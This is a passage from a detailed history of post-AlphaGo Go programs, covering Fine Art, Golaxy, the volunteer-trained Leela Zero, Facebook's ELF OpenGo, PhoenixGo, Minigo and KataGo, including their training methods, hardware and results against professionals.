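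DeepZenGo's value network was trained for a komi of 7.5, and training another for 6.5 would have required a new set of self-play games. One of the program's developers instead proposed scoring its rollouts with a komi of 5.5, so that the rollouts and the value network together would make it play roughly as if komi were 6.5. Wu and colleagues had a more thorough solution, a value network with 41 outputs, one for each komi from −12.5 to 27.5. The network also predicted who would own each point on the board at the end of the game. Their program won 67.6% of its games against a version with an ordinary value network, so rivals were already finding improvements that weren't in DeepMind's paper.

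### The UEC Cup and the official games of March 2017

The University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo had held the UEC Cup every year since 2007. Thirty programs entered in March 2017 by most counts, and 29 according to American Go E-Journal. DeepMind reportedly declined an invitation. In its first appearance, Fine Art won all 11 of its games, seven on the first day and four in the knockout rounds. It beat DeepZenGo twice, the second time in the final. Liu said both games were even for about the first 100 moves.

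The programs did not have equal hardware. Uberdude explained that teams could now connect to machines elsewhere, whereas in earlier years they had to bring their own computers and keep within a limit of 1,000 watts. Kato reported that Zen had run on one server with four GPUs and that Fine Art had beaten it easily. Tencent didn't announce what Fine Art ran on. The result shows that Tencent had the stronger complete system, but not how much of its advantage came from the software.

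A week later, on 26 March, the winner and the runner-up each played Ichiriki Ryo, a 7-dan professional, and both won. *The Power Report* (Power, 2017) noted that these were the event's first games without a handicap. Over the previous four years, programs had received three or four stones and won about half of their games. The time limits were shorter than in Cho's match but still serious. The forum post *Ichiriki Ryo 7p will play against bots JueYi and DeepZenGo* (pookpooi, 2017) lists Ichiriki's time as an hour plus one minute per move against Fine Art, and half as much against DeepZenGo.

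By the end of March 2017, Fine Art had played just one official game against a professional, Ichiriki. A player only as strong as Ichiriki would win such a game half the time. DeepZenGo had played seven in five months, winning three and losing four, which suggests that it was roughly level with top professionals.

Fine Art had played more than 500 online games, enough to measure its win rate well and to see that rate rise after an update. But most online games are fast and have low stakes, and professionals may use them to experiment. Short time limits usually hurt people more than programs, though Fan Hui did better against AlphaGo in his faster games. Fine Art's 90% win rate online is good evidence that it was stronger than the champions at that speed, but weaker evidence that it was stronger in games lasting several hours.

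Master, a version of AlphaGo, won all 60 of its online games weeks before Fine Art reached a 90% win rate. Some of those games were on the same server and against the same opponents. A program that wins 90% of its games would win 60 in a row only about once in 550 tries, so by this rough comparison, Fine Art was probably still weaker.

When AlphaGo retired in May 2017, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis put Fine Art and DeepZenGo at around 9-dan level, American Go E-Journal reported. That fits DeepZenGo's official results. It is less informative about Fine Art, because 9 dan includes everyone from Cho Chikun to Ke Jie and there is no higher professional rank for a program that beats most 9-dan players.

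### Two handicap stones, January 2018

Tencent upgraded Fine Art on 10 January 2018, then had it play professionals on Fox Go. Each professional got a two-stone head start, which is one way to measure a program that nearly always wins. Fine Art won 30 of 34 games. On 17 January it beat Ke Jie in 77 moves, according to the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones*. Ke said afterwards that he and Fine Art were about evenly matched when he had two stones.

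At a third of a stone per professional rank, two stones equal six ranks, or most of the distance from a new professional to a 9-dan. Fine Art still won 88% of the games, so the gap between it and these players was larger than two stones, at least in online play. Ten months earlier, it had been winning about as often against champions with no handicap, so either the upgrade or the work leading up to it had made the program much stronger.

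Handicap games are also difficult for a program built like the 2016 AlphaGo. Its value network was trained on even games, so it rates White as losing from the first move when Black has extra stones. The search picks moves that raise the chance of winning, but when every move seems to lose, the differences are tiny and the program may play aimlessly. Wu and colleagues wrote in May 2017 that, as far as they knew, no program with a value network had yet played handicap games in public. They used dynamic komi, which temporarily gives the program an easier target, such as losing by fewer points than expected, so that good moves stand out again. In their tests, this raised their program's win rate against another program from 50% to 57% when it gave two stones, and from 11% to 18% when it gave four. Tencent may have used a similar method, or Fine Art may have been so much stronger than its opponents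 that it didn't need one.

There is no good public evidence that Fine Art had switched to zero training, or adopted any other part of AlphaGo Zero's design, by this time. The International Go Federation's report gives results but not methods. The upgrade came 12 weeks after DeepMind published the AlphaGo Zero paper, which was long enough to copy parts of the design, such as the new network. Fine Art's team could have gained a lot from that without starting again from random play, but the idea that they did so is only a guess based on timing.

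Fine Art still lost some games in 2018. In April it lost to PhoenixGo, Tencent's other Go program, at a tournament in Fuzhou, according to *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go*. In November, Li Qincheng, a 9-dan professional, beat it convincingly at a Tencent tournament after taking a two-stone handicap, as Uberdude (2018) reported in *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT*.

Tencent never released Fine Art for general use, but in April 2018 it became the official training program of China's national team. In the magazine column 大橋 (2019), *人間×AI 人を超えた先にあるもの*, the Japanese professional Hirofumi Ohashi wrote that players in Japan and South Korea studied with free programs, and that Fine Art beat the best of these more than 90% of the time. Chinese players could therefore prepare answers to openings that their opponents had learned from weaker programs. Ohashi was advising a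 Japanese project that hoped to build a rival, so he had a reason to stress the gap, and the column gives no source for the 90% figure. If the figure is right, Fine Art was still well ahead of the free programs in 2019.

### Golaxy

Golaxy reached the top with far fewer resources, according to its developer. It grew out of a program from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Jin Xing, a computer scientist who had worked at IBM, Alibaba and Tencent, founded Thinker Technology in January 2018 to develop it further. The investment firm NCF Group funded the work, according to Sixth Tone's *Top Go Player Ke Jie Loses to Made-in-China AI* (2018).

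Golaxy made its debut on 12 April 2018 and won 28 of its first 30 games against professionals. According to its developers' *Golaxy Brief Introduction*, it played White without komi in these games, which is the smallest handicap a player can give. On 27 April it beat Ke Jie in 145 moves at an official event in Fuzhou. The developers also report 40 wins in 41 later games against professionals. Against other programs, Golaxy came second in a Tencent tournament in July 2018 and in August won the World AI Go Open, which DeepZenGo had won previously.

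Jin described the method in a May 2019 interview, which a forum user posted in translation (0714952377, *Interview with Golaxy developer Dr. Jinxing*). The team kept AlphaGo's basic structure and added two networks of its own, an "area network" for territory and a "score network" for the margin in points. A program that considers only its chance of winning often gives points away once it is safely ahead, since a win by half a point counts as much as a win by 20. Golaxy also tries to increase its lead. Jin said the program became much stronger when the team added these networks.

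Jin said in the interview that Golaxy used "a few dozen GPUs" for self-play and produced 10,000 to 20,000 games a day. AlphaGo Zero averaged about 725,000 games a day in its 40-day run. At Golaxy's rate, playing the same 29 million games would have taken four to eight years, and the company was only 16 months old at the time of the interview. If Jin's figures are right, Golaxy beat Ke Jie and won tournaments with a fraction of AlphaGo Zero's training games.

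But Jin didn't say how many games the Tsinghua program had already played, or whether Golaxy had learned from human games first. Jin thought human games gave a program a head start when resources were equal. The figures also can't be compared with those of other companies, because most kept their computing power secret. Jin said they did this to avoid such comparisons.

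## How did volunteers rebuild AlphaGo Zero as Leela Zero?

Leela Zero is a free Go program that Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian engineer, wrote by following the AlphaGo Zero paper. He published the code on 25 October 2017, six days after the paper appeared, and asked the public for the computing power to train it. Less than five months later, it beat a professional. Unlike the developers of Fine Art and Golaxy, Pascutto gave away the code and the weights. Facebook released another program, ELF OpenGo, in May 2018. Leela Zero took until 2019 to catch up with it, and by then had been training partly on games played by ELF's networks.

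### Why Pascutto asked for help

Pascutto hardly played Go, but he had written a chess program, Sjeng, and an earlier Go program, Leela. In *Zero performance*, Pascutto (2017) told the computer-go mailing list on 20 October that he had rebuilt AlphaGo Zero's 40-block network and timed it on a fast consumer graphics card. The card took 9.3 seconds for each self-play move, compared with DeepMind's 0.4, so he estimated it would take 1,700 years to play AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games. He suggested splitting the work among volunteers, but expected only about ten to join, or 80 at best.

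His timings also showed that one machine could handle the training if many others played the games. The card could train a new version of the network in about four and a half hours, but testing it over 400 games would take eight and a half days. At that speed, one of AlphaGo Zero's rounds of 25,000 training games would take about a year and a half. Each game is separate, so a slow home computer can contribute without holding up the others.

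Other programmers on the list advised Pascutto to begin with a smaller network. He agreed, and pointed out that a larger network could later learn from the smaller one's saved games.

He wanted Go players to have a program they could use. He said in Xinhua's *One man's Go program looks to remake AlphaGo Zero* (2018) that DeepMind had left them only a few games to study and that the companies with other strong programs did not publish their methods.

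Pascutto copied the paper's design closely, with one correction that Leela Zero's documentation explains. AlphaGo Zero's network received a grid filled with ones when Black was to move and with zeros when White was. The network treated everything beyond the board as zeros, so the edge stood out in this grid for Black but not for White. Leela Zero adds an 18th grid, filled with ones when White is to move, so the network can detect the edge equally well for both colors.

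### How hundreds of computers shared the work

Volunteers downloaded a small program that ran in the background on their own computers. The system worked as follows:

1. The volunteer's program downloaded the current best network from the project's server.
2. It played a game against itself, with 1,600 playouts per move, as AlphaGo Zero had.
3. It uploaded the game, including the winner and the share of playouts that the search had given to each move.
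4. A central machine trained new networks on the most recent games.
5. Each new network played about 400 test games against the current best, and replaced it after winning roughly 55% of them. From January 2018, the server could send these test games to volunteers too.

The uploads in the third step supplied the kind of training data that DeepMind had kept private.

Volunteers started playing games on 10 November, and the first games were close to random. In one, Black played in the center, White played near the side, both players passed, and White won by the 7.5 points of komi. A volunteer posted the log of this game in the forum thread *Leela Zero + AutoGTP for Windows released* (2017), where users also followed the project's growth. The project had 100 contributors by 15 November, and two days later it had 1,000 contributors and more than 50,000 games. According to Xinhua, about 500 people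 connected on a typical day over the following months, and never fewer than 200 at once. A forum user, yoyoma, roughly estimated that renting the computing power from a cloud service would cost $1.2 million.

Volunteers could contribute anonymously, which made joining easy but mistakes hard to trace. Some uploaded faulty data, according to the developers of SAI, a later program built on Leela Zero. The SAI team required its own volunteers to register so that it could contact anyone whose computer was sending bad games.

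### From one block to 40

The first network had one block with 8 filters (pattern detectors) per layer. The last had 40 blocks with 256 filters per layer, the same size as AlphaGo Zero's larger network. David Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, his paper on the program KataGo, estimated the computation needed to evaluate one position as the number of blocks times the square of the number of filters. The last column of the table applies this formula, scaled so that the 5-block network equals 1.

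| Period | Blocks | Filters | Relative cost per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network, 10 November 2017 | 1 | 8 | 0.003 |
| Early January 2018 | 5 | 64 | 1 |
| Mid-2018 | 15 | 192 | 27 |
| By August 2018 | 20 | 256 | 64 |
| 2019 to February 2021 | 40 | 256 | 128 |

Starting with a small network meant that early mistakes wasted much less computation. A user called Aram wrote in the forum thread *Leela Zero Stuck* (2018) that one bug made progress extremely slow for the first 800,000 games. Aram was writing on 3 January, so the project lost less than eight weeks to this bug. With a 40-block network, each position in those games would have taken about 128 times as much computation. Wu estimated that bugs slowed learning during the first 10–15% of the run.

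A larger network did not immediately make the program stronger. In August 2018, one of the new 20-block networks won only 11 of 50 games against a 15-block network when both had the same thinking time, although the project rated the larger one higher. A user explained in *LZ's progression* (2018) that the project's tests gave both networks the same number of playouts, so they did not account for the extra time the larger one took for each playout.

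Leela Zero's ratings could also overstate its progress, because the project added up each new network's gain in its test match against the one before. Vargo (2018), in *LZ's progression*, checked this for 11 promotions between April and May 2018. The gains added up to 456 Elo points, which meant the newest network should beat the oldest in 93% of games. In a 100-game match it won 78, which corresponds to a gain of about 220 points.

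Luck probably explains much of the difference. A network that happened to do well in its 400 games was more likely to pass, so the passing networks' scores were too high on average. A new network might also have learned to beat its predecessor in particular, without improving as much against other opponents. The project's chart eventually exceeded 13,000 points, but those points are not comparable to AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185.

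### The first wins against professionals

By early January 2018, Leela Zero had reached 4 dan on the Fox server, after more than 200 games against people. On 15 March it beat the professional Hajin Lee in an announced game. Users in the forum thread *Hajin Lee (Haylee) vs. Leela Zero, March 15, 21:00 UTC, OGS* (Bonobo, 2018) said it ran on four consumer graphics cards and took about 10 seconds per move. The software gave the margin as 2.5 points, but one user counted 7.5 because the software seemed to have scored one corner wrongly.

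One game is weak evidence, but in early April Xinhua reported that Leela Zero had beaten many Chinese professionals, including national champions, on the online platform Yike Weiqi. Xinhua did not say how many games it had lost. At the end of the month, Leela Zero finished third in the computer tournament in Fuzhou, behind Tencent's PhoenixGo and Fine Art. These results show that it could beat professionals within six months of the AlphaGo Zero paper, but not that it was stronger than the best of them.

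Leela Zero still made some very amateurish mistakes in the games on Yike Weiqi. Pascutto said such gaps in knowledge were more noticeable in a program without human knowledge to fill them. Ladders (long forced chases) were a recurring problem. Early on, some users blamed the small network. Each convolution passes information only one point across the board. The 5-block network had 11 convolutions, but a ladder between opposite corners can cover 12 points or more. Pascutto replied that information from both ends could meet in the middle, and that the network's final layers covered the whole board.

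Network size was probably not the main cause of Leela Zero's weakness at ladders. David Wu, who later wrote KataGo, found that a network could learn to read long ladders when he trained it specifically to spot stones that could not escape. Leela Zero had no such training. One user suggested that both sides in self-play misjudged the same ladders, so neither exploited the mistakes and the network never learned from them. Leela Zero still lost games because of ladders after it had 40 blocks, according to users in *Leela Zero progress thread*. ELF OpenGo had the same weakness, according to *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go*.

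### Help from a stronger program

On 2 May 2018, Tian and Zitnick released the code and weights of ELF OpenGo, their reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero's method (*Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, 2018). ELF had beaten Leela Zero by 980 games to 18. The two programs' networks were similar enough that volunteers soon converted ELF's weights to run in Leela Zero. A week after the release, the converted network won 94% of its games against Leela Zero's own best network.

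The project then had volunteers' computers play games using ELF's network, and the central machine trained Leela Zero on those games as well as Leela Zero's own. 361points' *Facebook ELF Influence On LeelaZero Opening Patterns* dates the first use of ELF's weights to around the beginning of May. Wu concluded that the stronger games probably made Leela Zero learn faster than it would have alone.

From May 2018, Leela Zero's strength depended partly on the 2,000 GPUs Facebook had used to train ELF. Its strength before then is therefore the best evidence of what volunteers could achieve with only the paper and donated computers.

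Even with this help, catching up took about a year. In May 2018, Vargo thought Leela Zero might pass ELF in three or four weeks if it kept improving at the same rate. But later that year a newer ELF network still won 18 of 20 games against it with equal thinking time. Some users blamed the project's rules. One user in *Leela Zero progress thread* argued that the 15-block networks had no chance of catching a 20-block program, and that the 55% requirement kept rejecting useful improvements.

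The date when Leela Zero finally passed ELF depends on how the two are compared:

- With equal playouts, it was ahead by the first half of 2019. Wu tested its networks up to number 225 with 1,600 playouts per move, and the last several were well above ELF.
- With equal thinking time, the two were about even. ELF's 20-block network needed roughly half as long per playout, so Vargo, in *LZ's progression*, gave it twice as many. ELF won 19 games to network 213's 18. In May 2019, another user's first tests of network 226 put Leela Zero ahead in longer searches, but others still found ELF stronger for the same time.

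Leela Zero passed ELF about 18 months after its first training game if the two programs are compared at equal playouts, but there is no clear date if they are compared at equal thinking time.

### How much slower the volunteers were

Pascutto estimated that the volunteers' computers were together several hundred times slower than DeepMind's. AlphaZero had used about 5,000 chips for self-play, and he counted each as four high-end graphics cards, or 20,000 cards in total. If the project was 200 to 400 times slower, the volunteers supplied the equivalent of 50 to 100 cards.

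Leela Zero also progressed more slowly in calendar time. AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, while Leela Zero took 125 days, more than 80 times as long, to beat Hajin Lee. Beating one professional is a lower standard than passing the program that beat Lee Sedol. In the Jane Street paper *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu wrote that Leela Zero needed more than a year to reach the top level, compared with several days for AlphaZero.

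But slower training doesn't necessarily take more computation. In Wu's rough comparison, Leela Zero seemed to need less self-play computation than ELF to reach the same rating. Part of this advantage came from his method. He compared the programs at equal playouts, which favored Leela Zero's larger networks, and he didn't count the computation used to produce the games Leela Zero had borrowed from ELF. A slow run also wastes less computation, because fewer of its games come from outdated networks. The volunteers' main handicap was having so few computers at any one time.

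No one knows whether Leela Zero ever matched AlphaGo Zero, because people outside DeepMind could not play against the original. When the project had played 11.4 million games, one user compared that number with DeepMind's published chart and guessed that Leela Zero was near Master's level. Another user had earlier guessed that it needed 532 more days to catch AlphaGo Zero. Both guesses relied on ratings or game counts that could not be compared reliably between the two programs, especially once ELF was supplying some of the data.

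### The end of the run

Progress slowed in 2019. In a 400-game match reported in *LZ's progression* (2019), network 240 beat network 230 in 58% of games, a gain of only about 58 Elo points over ten promotions. By December, the volunteers had played 500,000 games without producing a network that passed the test. Pascutto lowered the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) one last time and said the run would be almost over if this failed. In a message quoted by Sigaty in *End of Leela Zero Development January 31 2020?* (2019), he wrote that he had no time or energy for a second run. He planned to keep the server running until the end of January 2020.

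The last adjustment helped, and three new networks passed within days. The server stayed open for another year and closed on 15 February 2021, after running for more than three years. The project's website directed visitors to SAI and KataGo. By then other programmers had widely used the code, including a team that adapted it for chess as Leela Chess Zero in early 2018. Volunteers were still training new networks for KataGo in 2026.

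## How did Facebook and other companies reproduce AlphaZero in the open?

Engineers at Facebook, Tencent and Google each built a program from DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers, trained it on their employer's computers and made the weights public. Facebook released ELF OpenGo, which later helped Leela Zero, on 2 May 2018, six and a half months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. By then, ELF had won 14 out of 14 games against top professionals. Tencent released PhoenixGo nine days later. Minigo, a project by Google employees outside DeepMind, started before ELF but took much longer to reach the same level.

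### What Facebook already had

Tian and Zitnick wrote in their release post that the work had begun "earlier this year", so the first version took four months at most. The team had a head start because Yuandong Tian had co-written darkforest, Facebook's earlier Go program. ELF OpenGo reused darkforest's Go engine, which applies the rules and scores finished games, and takes about 1.2 microseconds per move.

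The team also had ELF, software Facebook had first built to train programs to play real-time strategy games, so it didn't have to build its self-play system from scratch. ELF ran many games at once in a fast programming language, collected the positions in which a program had to choose a move, and sent them to a neural network in batches. For Go, the team extended ELF so that one server could direct up to 2,000 machines.

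In the slides *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, Tian estimated that a single GPU would take 15.5 years to play the 4.9 million games of AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run.

### 2,000 GPUs in place of Google's chips

AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs for self-play and 64 to train the network. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that used 2,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs for self-play and eight more for training.

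In the team's tests, the number of positions a GPU evaluated per second rose almost in proportion to the batch size up to 16 positions, then more slowly up to 128. A single game can't supply batches that large, so the team had 32 self-play workers share each GPU. Each worker ran eight threads, so up to 256 positions could be waiting at once, and the team capped the batch at 128. The team also used numbers with half the usual precision, which GPUs process faster. With 1,600 playouts per move, each GPU played about one move per second, compared with 2.5 per second for AlphaGo Zero.

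Sharing the GPUs slowed each game to about an hour, but the training machine produced a new network every 10 to 15 minutes. At first the team copied AlphaGo Zero's procedure, including the 55% test, and whenever a network passed, every machine abandoned its unfinished games and started again. About 100 GPUs played only the test games.

The team then switched to AlphaZero's procedure, which has no test. Machines picked up the latest network in the middle of a game, so one network might play the opening and another the endgame. The team could now play more than five times as many games on the same hardware. Tian and colleagues found that mixing networks within a game had only a mild effect on training. The pool of recent games already came from more than 25 different networks.

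To compare the two procedures, they trained a 5-block network with each for 12 hours on the same hardware. The network trained with the AlphaZero procedure won 100 games to 0. Most of the difference probably came from the AlphaZero procedure playing more games in that time, so the result isn't evidence that each game was more useful for training. On a system whose games finish before the next network is ready, waiting would waste less time and the gap might be smaller.

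### The prototype's matches in April 2018

Facebook tested a network with 20 blocks and 224 filters per layer, which the team later called the prototype, against four South Korean professionals. Kim Ji-seok, Shin Jin-seo, Park Yeonghun and Choi Cheolhan ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. The prototype played five games against each of them and won all 20, including six played after the release.

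The conditions favored the professionals. The program ran on one GPU, used about 50 seconds and 80,000 playouts for each move, and did not search during its opponent's turn. The professionals had no time limit, and Facebook paid them and offered a significant bonus for a win. Games usually lasted three to four hours, and the longest took more than six.

This is better evidence than the fast online games that Fine Art had played, although 20 games is a small number. A program with an 86% chance of winning each game would win 20 in a row about once in 20 tries, so the prototype's true win rate against these players was probably above 86%. In some games the prototype's estimate of its chances dropped suddenly, partly because of mistakes with ladders, but the professionals couldn't keep their advantage.

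The first two games used a version with weaker weights and only 20,000 playouts per move, according to PyTorch's *Releases*, the page where Facebook posted the game records. Tian also reported 27 wins and no losses against Taiwanese professionals with just 2,000 playouts per move, but did not name the players or give the time limits.

The opponent in the 980–18 match was Leela Zero, the strongest open-source program at the time, using its 15-block network of 25 April. Facebook had first announced a score of 200–0. After the Leela Zero team pointed out a problem, Facebook found that its setup had given Leela Zero less time than intended. It replayed the match with 50 seconds per move for both programs, and the score was 198–2. The 980–18 match, on 3 May, used the same time limit and the same type of GPU for both sides. Two of its 1,000 games froze and didn't count. The score implies a lead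 of about 700 Elo points.

### A second run that others could check

Even Facebook could not repeat the training that produced the prototype, because its team had mixed parts of the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero procedures and changed the code during training. The weights were public, so others could confirm that the prototype played well, but they could not determine which changes had mattered.

Facebook therefore trained a new network from random weights with fixed code and published the results in February 2019. The network had 20 blocks and 256 filters, like the smaller AlphaGo Zero. Training took about 16 days, 20 million self-play games and 1.5 million batches of 2,048 positions. The team divided the run into three equal stages and cut the learning rate tenfold after each of the first two.

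Tian and colleagues reported that the network became superhuman after nine days. They based this on games against the prototype, since no professionals played the new network. It matched the prototype after about a million batches and was winning 60% of games against it by the end of training. The version they released, from shortly before the end, was about 150 points stronger than the prototype. They called it "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's 20-block networks but had no way to test this.

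The release included the 20 million games and 1,500 networks saved during training. Facebook (2019) said that most researchers couldn't afford to repeat the run even with the code, and that self-play needed the most hardware. With the saved games, they could study or train networks without running self-play themselves. The code was harder to reuse. The developers warned on its home page, PyTorch's *ELF*, that it was early research code with "quite a few hacks" for Facebook's own systems. They stopped maintaining it in December 2020.

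Go players benefited sooner. An official of the Korea Baduk Association said in Facebook's announcement that almost every competitive professional in South Korea had been using ELF to analyze games.

Tanksley and Wunsch (2019) argued in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* that rebuilding a system without the original code is harder than rerunning it but confirms the result more convincingly. A rerun can repeat a hidden mistake in the code that a newly written program probably won't contain. Facebook's second run is therefore good evidence that the published method works, though it can't confirm DeepMind's exact ratings or training times.

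### Ladders and uneven progress

ELF never mastered ladders. The team collected 100 ladder positions from games the prototype had played on a server for Go programs, and tested the new network on them throughout training. Its results got worse after each cut in the learning rate and then recovered, but the network still made mistakes late in the run. Searching with 6,400 playouts instead of 1,600 helped but didn't solve the problem.

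The program struggled with ladders partly because only one move is correct at each step and the result becomes clear only at the end. If the search had a 90% chance of following the correct move each time, it would follow a 30-move ladder to the end in only about 4% of playouts, so most playouts would return a misleading result. Facebook also suspected that the network was memorizing ladders of particular lengths instead of learning the general pattern. Tian said the program was so strong anyway because it chose other moves to avoid these situations.

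The network improved over the whole run, but its overall strength also varied a lot from one version to the next, even against much weaker opponents, and lowering the learning rate didn't make it steadier. Between 300,000 and 400,000 batches, the network got worse. A rating calculated like Leela Zero's, from each version's gain over the last, didn't show this decline. Tian and colleagues found it by holding a tournament among versions from the whole run.

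Early in training, the network also overestimated White's chances. Black resigned too soon, so White won most of the recorded games, which could have reinforced the mistake. The team corrected this by training on equal numbers of Black and White wins. Later, the team tried training to 2 million batches with an even lower learning rate. The network barely improved and became less stable, probably because the latest networks were nearly identical and played overly similar games.

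### PhoenixGo

PhoenixGo came from a few engineers who worked on machine translation for WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. They followed the AlphaGo Zero paper and, as far as the forum user Uberdude knew, had no connection with the Fine Art team. They trained the program on WeChat's servers during idle time. A summary of the WeChat Backend Team's own account, *How PhoenixGo Turned AlphaGo Zero into a Champion AI Using Cloud Resources*, mentions thousands of servers with ordinary processors instead of GPUs, but doesn't give the number of training games.

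By the end of January 2018, less than four months after the AlphaGo Zero paper, PhoenixGo was playing on the Fox server under the name BensonDarr. It had won more than 200 games in a row by the end of April. The streak is hard to interpret because PhoenixGo's opponents ranged from top professionals to amateurs.

PhoenixGo's win over Fine Art and Leela Zero at the Fuzhou tournament that month is better evidence. Uberdude had thought Fine Art was slightly stronger, because it gave professionals larger handicaps, and suggested PhoenixGo might have been lucky. A few games between programs of similar strength can't establish which is stronger.

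Tencent released PhoenixGo on 11 May, according to *微信团队开源围棋AI技术PhoenixGo,复现AlphaGo Zero论文* (李 and 路). The release contained the playing program and a 20-block network, which could play at a professional level on one GPU (TechNode, 2018). The team kept the training code private because it depended on Tencent's internal cloud system. Its engineers said they had made training more efficient, but unlike with ELF, outsiders couldn't inspect or reuse the improvements.

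### Minigo

Minigo was an independent project by Go enthusiasts, with computing power from Google but no connection to DeepMind. It grew out of MuGo, Brian Lee's version of the 2016 AlphaGo. The developers wanted readable code others could learn from, and said they weren't trying to build the strongest program. They also kept an unusually frank log of what went wrong, titled *Results*. The table shows four of their runs.

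| Dates | Board and hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 9 by 9, about 1,000 processor cores | Reached a middling amateur level in two weeks |
| December 2017 to January 2018 | 19 by 19, GPUs | Beat basic programs but consistently lost to the best |
| 19 July to 1 August 2018 | 19 by 19, about 600 TPUs, 14 million games | Beat every professional who tried it but lost to Leela Zero |
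| 28 August to 14 September 2018 | 19 by 19, TPUs, 22 million games | Beat the July version but was still weaker than ELF and Leela Zero |

In *Minigo*, Jackson and Hoak measured 7.7 playouts per second on an ordinary processor and 250 on a GPU, about 32 times as many. If the ratio was similar for PhoenixGo, a thousand processors would have done the work of only about 30 GPUs.

Minigo's early runs suffered from bugs that were hard to notice because the program kept improving. In the first run, the developers misconfigured batch normalization, a step that keeps the numbers inside a network in a suitable range. They thought the mistake had slowed learning about tenfold. The program still learned to play reasonably well on the small board, so they assumed the code would work on the full one. They were still fixing the same part of the network after 500,000 games of the second run. A third run,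 in January 2018, ended when they found that a rewrite of the data system meant the network was training on what was effectively noise.

Facebook's team had a similar experience when it accidentally reduced the weight of the move-prediction term in the loss to 1/362 of its proper value. The network still reached about amateur dan level before its progress almost stopped.

From July 2018, Minigo had hundreds of TPUs and could complete a full run in two weeks. Its September run played slightly more games than AlphaZero had in the preprint, but the program remained weaker than ELF. Among the changes the developers tried, using smaller batches in the search made little difference, and starting from professional games made the network stronger at first but weaker by the end.

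The change that finally worked was to how the search valued moves it hadn't tried yet. PUCT needs an average result for every move, including those with no playouts. For untried moves, Minigo had used the average of the position before them. Its developers learned on a Leela Chess Zero forum that AlphaGo Zero had instead counted untried moves as losses. They had considered this setting but rejected it as unreasonable, because it makes the search follow one promising move very deeply before looking at alternatives.

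They adopted it in the middle of their 14th version, and the network quickly became much stronger. For the first time, Minigo could read ladders consistently. It also beat the last network Leela Zero produced before training on ELF's games. *Minigo* (2019) reported that a new ten-day run on 800 TPUs produced a program that played evenly with Leela Zero and ELF. The developers had spent at least ten months on weaker versions before such a run succeeded.

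## How did KataGo reach the same strength with far less computation?

KataGo is a free Go program that David Wu, a programmer at the trading firm Jane Street, published in February 2019. Like AlphaZero, it started from random play and learned only from games against itself. In June 2019, after 19 days of training on at most 28 GPUs, it beat ELF OpenGo, which Facebook had trained on 2,000 GPUs of the same type. KataGo played fewer games, searched less on most turns, and learned more from each game. Wu measured the effects of six changes to AlphaZero's method. Together they seem to explain about a ninefold reduction in computation, out of a total reduction of roughly fiftyfold.

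### A personal project on borrowed GPUs

Wu wrote on Jane Street's blog that he started the project outside work around early 2018. He first trained networks on professionals' games, which takes far less hardware than self-play. Two of KataGo's main improvements, global pooling and ownership prediction, came directly from those experiments, according to the project's training history. Wu could test many of his other ideas only with self-play, and Jane Street helped him get the GPUs for it.

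AlphaZero had left a lot of room for improvement. In *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited Go Magic interview, Wu said DeepMind had deliberately avoided Go-specific improvements and more complex algorithms to show how well a simple method could work. Wu found that many of his additions worked, although for a while people had taken DeepMind's approach to mean that it was best to add nothing.

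The first serious run took seven days in February 2019 and used up to 35 GPUs. It ended just below the strength of one of Leela Zero's 15-block networks, which Wu considered a strong professional level or perhaps barely superhuman. He then fixed some major bugs and chose better settings. The 19-day run followed in May and June and passed the February run's final strength after about three and a half days, with fewer GPUs. On 18 June, veikko (2019) told Go players in *A new run of KataGo released* that they could download the result.

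This table shows the 19-day run. The ratings compare programs at 1,600 playouts per move, on a scale where ELF is at about zero. The human levels are Wu's rough estimates.

| Network | Last day in use | Games so far | Elo | Rough level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 blocks, 96 filters | 0.75 | 0.4 million | −1,276 | Strong or top amateur |
| 10 blocks, 128 filters | 1.75 | 1.0 million | −850 | Strong professional |
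| 15 blocks, 192 filters | 7.5 | 2.5 million | −329 | Superhuman |
| 20 blocks, 256 filters | 19 | 4.2 million | +76 | Superhuman |

KataGo started with a small network, an idea copied from Leela Zero. It trained each larger network on the games it already had, and switched to the larger network once that network made better predictions than the smaller one.

### More games from the same computation

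Self-play produces much more data about moves than about who is winning. A game of 250 moves gives the network 250 searches to learn from but only one result, so its estimates of who is winning improve slowly. Shorter searches would produce more games and therefore more results, but the network would learn from worse moves. AlphaZero used 800 playouts on every turn, a compromise between more results and better moves.

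KataGo varies the number of playouts from turn to turn. At the start of the 19-day run, it made a full search of 600 playouts on a random quarter of turns and a fast search of 100 on the rest. Only the positions with a full search became training examples. The average was 225 playouts per turn, so KataGo could play about 2.7 times as many games as it could with 600 playouts on every turn. After two days, Wu raised the limits to 1,000 and 200.

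### Trying unlikely moves without learning to play them

Random noise alone, as in AlphaGo Zero's search, may not be enough to find a good move that the network has rated as unlikely. Such a move can look bad until the search has followed it several moves deep, so one or two playouts may never show that it works.

KataGo forces the search to continue. Once a move in the current position has received any playouts, the search gives it at least this many:

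forced playouts = √(2 × P × total playouts)

P is the move's probability after adding the noise. If P is 2.5% and there have been 600 playouts so far, the minimum is the square root of 30, or about 5.5. Wu found that enforcing this minimum used only a few percent more playouts on average.

Most of these moves are bad, so a network that copied the search's visit counts would learn to give them too much probability. KataGo therefore prunes the counts before training. For every move except the most visited one, it subtracts the forced playouts that PUCT would not have chosen given the search's final results. It also drops any move left with a single playout. If a forced move turns out to be good, PUCT keeps choosing it, so it keeps its visits.

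### Seeing the whole board

AlphaZero's convolutional network needs many layers to carry information across the board, but in Go a local decision can depend on something far away. In a ko, for example, two players could keep capturing the same stone back and forth forever, so the rules forbid an immediate recapture. A player who wants to recapture first makes a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. The right move in one corner can therefore depend on the threats available in another.

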